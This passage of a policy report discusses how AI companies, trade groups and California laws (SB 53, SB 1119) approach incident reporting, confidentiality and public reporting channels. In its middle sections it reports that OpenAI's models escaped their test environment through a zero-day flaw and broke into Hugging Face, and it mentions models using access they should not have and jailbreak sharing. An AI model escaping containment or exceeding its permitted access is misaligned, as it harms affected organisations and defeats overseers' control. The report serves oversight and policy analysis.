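The associations' letters can't be read as statements by Google or Meta, because a joint letter has to suit many companies. In July the associations acknowledged "areas of competing viewpoints in industry", and that September Anthropic departed sharply from their position by endorsing SB 53.

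Google announced on July 30, 2025 that it would sign the EU Code of Practice. It signed the whole Code, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Google therefore accepted the Code's duty to report serious incidents to European regulators, which is broader than the duty in SB 53. It also accepted the Code's much weaker commitment to help users and other third parties report incidents.

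Google signed the Code with some reluctance. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the company remained concerned that the AI Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe (Kroet, 2025). Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) quotes him warning about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and "requirements that expose trade secrets". Incident reports could contain trade secrets, but Walker did not single them out.

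Meta had refused to sign twelve days earlier. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went beyond the scope of the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected to the Code as a whole, which doesn't show that Meta opposed incident reporting. By refusing to sign, Meta avoided the Code's specific deadlines but remained subject to the AI Act's own reporting duty.

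KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that after Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson said the company supported "balanced AI regulation" and called the law a positive step towards it. The law requires developers to report incidents and gives the public a channel to report them too, so Meta was praising a law that included hybrid reporting. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's endorsement, which came while the bill could still fail and specifically welcomed the requirement for developers to report.

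The argument about downstream incidents matters more to Meta than to a company that only sells access to its models, because Meta has released many of its Llama models for anyone to download. Meta would have benefited from the exemption for modified models that the associations requested in September, but that doesn't show that Meta asked for it.

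## Do AI companies want reporting confidential and limited to developers?

AI companies generally favor keeping incident reports confidential, as is commonly believed, although part of the industry began pressing for disclosure after the July 2026 break-ins. There is much less evidence for another common belief, that they want to exclude the public and have reports come only from developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the trade associations mostly leave the public out of their own proposals, but none of them appears to have openly opposed a reporting channel for the public.

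### Why companies want confidentiality

The most familiar reason for confidentiality is to protect trade secrets. An incident report may reveal details that rivals would like to know about how a developer trains, tests or monitors its models. The trade associations wanted more freedom to redact such details from published documents, and Anthropic's proposed federal law would exempt incident reports from public records laws, as SB 53 already does.

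Reports can also help attackers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July through a zero-day vulnerability, a previously unknown software flaw. If OpenAI had immediately published every step the models took, attackers could have used the same flaw before anyone fixed it.

The remaining reason is to encourage candor. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI developers support, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. It also advised against rules under which sharing information in an industry forum could trigger a duty to report it to a government.

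The Forum's argument was about voluntary sharing, where a worried company can stay silent. It is weaker for mandatory reports, which a developer must file. But it still partly applies, because SB 53 requires only a short description of the incident, and a developer that expects the press to publish its report will probably write as little as it can.

### What confidentiality costs

Arnold and Llerena, who write for LawAI, a legal research organization, accept that companies need clear confidentiality rules. They would let companies anonymize and aggregate some reports so that nobody suffers for looking for problems. But they want governments to pass information to people who can use it, including the public where appropriate. They argue that if reports stay inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

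California's Cal OES may be such an agency. It lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Cal OES justifies mandatory reporting as a way to inform "the government and the public", but the public will see only an annual summary of the incident reports.

In the Hugging Face case, outsiders raised useful questions once the basic facts were public. Academics, skeptics and employees of rival companies asked how hard the test environment had been to escape, what instructions the models had received, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behavior before. The answers matter because a carelessly built test environment calls for better engineering, whereas an escape from a very secure one suggests that other developers may soon have the same problem.

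Anonymized summaries are the usual compromise. A regulator could tell every developer that a model had reached the internet through a flaw in a certain kind of software, without naming the company or describing its training methods. But there are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful may well reveal which company it describes. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that were publicly known to have trained a model above SB 53's computing threshold. An annual total would protect the company, but other developers would learn almost nothing from it.

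Delayed publication may work better than anonymity, at least for security details. Security researchers often wait to publish a software flaw until there is a fix. But some failures of AI agents have no fix to wait for. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs pointed out that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A rule that delays publication would therefore need a fixed deadline, or companies could delay indefinitely.

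### How the Frontier Model Forum shares information

The Forum's members already exchange some safety information confidentially. All of them signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

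The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)
- attempts to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon

A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving its threat detection and testing its own models. The Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026. It also said its legal and technical arrangements protected intellectual property and kept members within antitrust law, which can restrict what competitors tell each other.

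The Forum's information sharing is useful, but it isn't an incident reporting system. A member might share a weakness that an incident revealed, but the Forum describes the sharing as voluntary. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement isn't public, so it is unclear how the Forum enforces it, if at all. The commenter thought private channels could still help, since a company's lawyers may let it share sensitive research with other labs that they would never let it publish.

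The agreement leaves out some people and organizations that clearly need to know about incidents. If an Anthropic model escaped through a flaw in a widely used testing tool, Anthropic could warn five other companies through the Forum. xAI and Hugging Face might use the same tool, but they aren't members. Governments, independent researchers and users wouldn't receive the information through the agreement either.

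The Frontier Model Forum's founding mandate was broader and included civil society and government, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum now plans to bring in other frontier developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than mandatory reporting, because too many minor reports would hide the serious ones. That concern is reasonable, but the recommendation makes the Forum's narrow membership matter more. If companies shared near misses only through the Forum as it now stands, a regulator might hear nothing until someone got hurt.

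### What Hugging Face's chief executive asked for

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made one of the clearest demands for disclosure from inside the industry, first to OpenAI. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he posted on July 25, 2026, after meeting OpenAI's executives, that he had asked for details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them, and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defenses. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, had reported the day before that other AI executives were also pressing OpenAI to publish more.

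In an August 2 interview, CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), Delangue addressed regulators and policymakers, calling for "mandatory disclosures" of cyberattacks by AI agents so that everyone could learn from them. He wanted people to see the agent traces, which record what engineers asked the agents to do and what steps the agents took. He said people could use these to tell whether a human, the wider system or the AI had made the mistake.

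Delangue didn't name a deadline or a government body to receive the disclosures. Representative Nathaniel Moran had proposed a bill in June that would give companies seven days to report breaches to the US Commerce Department, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. Delangue seems to have wanted more public disclosure than that, because he spoke of everyone learning from the attacks.

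Hugging Face has a commercial interest in mandatory disclosure, which would mainly embarrass companies that build closed models. Its platform hosts open models, and Delangue argued in the same interview that open models make the world safer than keeping powerful systems "behind closed doors". His demand also conflicts with the concern about attackers, since a full trace of the July break-in would presumably have included the steps for exploiting the zero-day vulnerability.

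His description of his own company's position was better supported. Hugging Face counted about 17,000 actions by the intruder over four and a half days. It reported the attack to the authorities and the public, which he said it had to do. If he was right, the victim had a legal duty to report the break-in, while the developer of the models arguably had none.

Two days after the interview, Hugging Face backed a more cautious proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations, published the draft, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented it as a way for organizations to learn from AI security incidents confidentially. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Hugging Face led the drafting with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike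 and Red Hat. Participants would report near misses as well as incidents.

Reporting under SAFE would be confidential only at first. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security limits. This would give defenders time to respond while still making some information public. Participating companies would also have to preserve detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

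Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. The alliance was then a week old, so their absence is weak evidence of what they thought of the proposal. SAFE and Delangue's demand are both about what companies should disclose, and neither would give ordinary users an official way to report an incident to a government.

### Has any company opposed or supported a public channel?

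The Frontier Model Forum probably comes closest to treating reporting as something only developers do. A table in its May brief lists the direction of incident reporting as "typically industry → authority". The word "typically" shows that this describes existing systems, and the Forum doesn't argue that users should be barred from reporting. It recommends defining incidents with input from those who will have to report them, but doesn't recommend seeking input from the people incidents harm.

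The evidence that companies support a public channel is also indirect. Anthropic backed SB 53 when the bill already included a public channel, but praised only the developer's duty to report. OpenAI has since backed SB 1119, another California bill with a public channel, which sets safety rules for companion chatbots that children use. Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026 (Chapter 190, Statutes of 2026).

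GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires the attorney general to set up a "public incident reporting mechanism" by January 1, 2028, through which consumers can submit complaints about companion chatbots. From July 1, 2027, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must also give third parties a way to report child safety incidents directly to the company.

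A complaint to the attorney general doesn't have to involve a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk, so parents should find this channel much easier to use than the one under SB 53. However, SB 1119 doesn't require the attorney general to review every complaint. It also doesn't require companies to report individual incidents to the state, although they must submit summaries of independent safety audits. The law therefore lets the public report incidents to the government without requiring developers to do so, which is almost the reverse of what Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed for frontier AI.

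In a letter to Newsom dated August 28, OpenAI (2026) said that it "strongly supports" SB 1119. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, listed the provisions it backed, including age checks, audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising, but mentioned neither reporting channel. OpenAI is unlikely to have overlooked them, because Senator Padilla's office had promoted a public incident reporting mechanism as one of the bill's main features. The Senate gave final approval to the bill, which contained both channels, on August 31 by 39 votes to none, and Lehane endorsed it again on September 9.

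This shows that OpenAI is willing to accept a public channel, at least for children's chatbots. OpenAI may not have wanted one, since a company can back a bill despite disliking one of its provisions, and it may not accept one for incidents in its own research.

Legislators made SB 1119 less open before it became law. An earlier version would have let users of a company's reporting channel read each other's reports, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final law doesn't. Legislators also dropped an annual public report by the attorney general on the safety audits, according to the versions of the bill collected by CalMatters (2026). It is unclear who asked for these changes. As with SB 53, the public kept its right to report.

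### Reporting to the company instead

AI companies already take reports from outsiders. Many run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, and most accept complaints by email or through a form in the product. OpenAI's bounty, launched in 2023, covered security flaws in its systems but excluded most problems with its models' output, while a program Anthropic expanded in 2024 paid for certain jailbreaks. Bounties are better suited to researchers who can reproduce a flaw than to people harmed by a chatbot.

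*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a system for problems other than security bugs. Developers would document what each model is for, so that people could judge whether a given behavior was a flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The panel would address a weakness of company-run channels, where the company decides whether its own product has failed.

Even companies that favor openness face questions about their reporting channels. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress wrote to Hugging Face three days before Delangue's television interview to ask how people could notify the company that tools on its platform had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

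Companies and governments can respond to a report in different ways. If a chatbot encourages a 14-year-old to skip meals and his mother reports it to the company, the company can look up the session and change the model's behavior, perhaps within days. The state attorney general can't do that, but may have received forty similar complaints about the same chatbot and can sue for up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation. If the mother tells only the company, the state may never learn of the pattern.

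Reporting an incident to the company can also make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know. For example, a detailed message from a victim could start the 15-day reporting period under SB 53. But the victim may never find out whether the developer reported anything. SB 53 gives some employees more information. LawAI notes that large developers must send monthly updates to staff who raise concerns through their internal channel, and must tell the board about these disclosures every quarter. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, even though they may be the first to spot a problem.

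### Are reports from the public worth having?

The best argument for relying on developers is that they have the evidence. A developer can examine its logs, rerun the model and find out what changed before an incident, while a user usually has only a screenshot and a guess about the cause. Members of the public may also report rude answers, factual errors or frightening role-play, which somebody has to separate from the few serious cases. The Frontier Model Forum's point about excessive reports concerned companies, but it applies even more to the public, who have no compliance staff to screen their reports.

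This is a good reason to sort public reports and ask better questions on the form, but not to refuse them. An investigator doesn't need a user to explain why a model misbehaved. The date, the product and a copy of the conversation may be enough for an agency to ask the developer for the rest, if it has the power to do so. Members of the public are even less able than developers to tell whether an incident shows deception or increased risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law shouldn't require developers to know this before they report an incident, because finding it out is the purpose of reporting.

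Developers also miss incidents, and sometimes have reason to keep quiet about the ones they find. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it five days before OpenAI revealed its own part in it. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face's account would have been the only public sign of the attack.

No one yet knows how many public reports about frontier AI are useful. California's portal could eventually show this, but only if Cal OES publishes how many reports it receives from the public and how many it sets aside unread.
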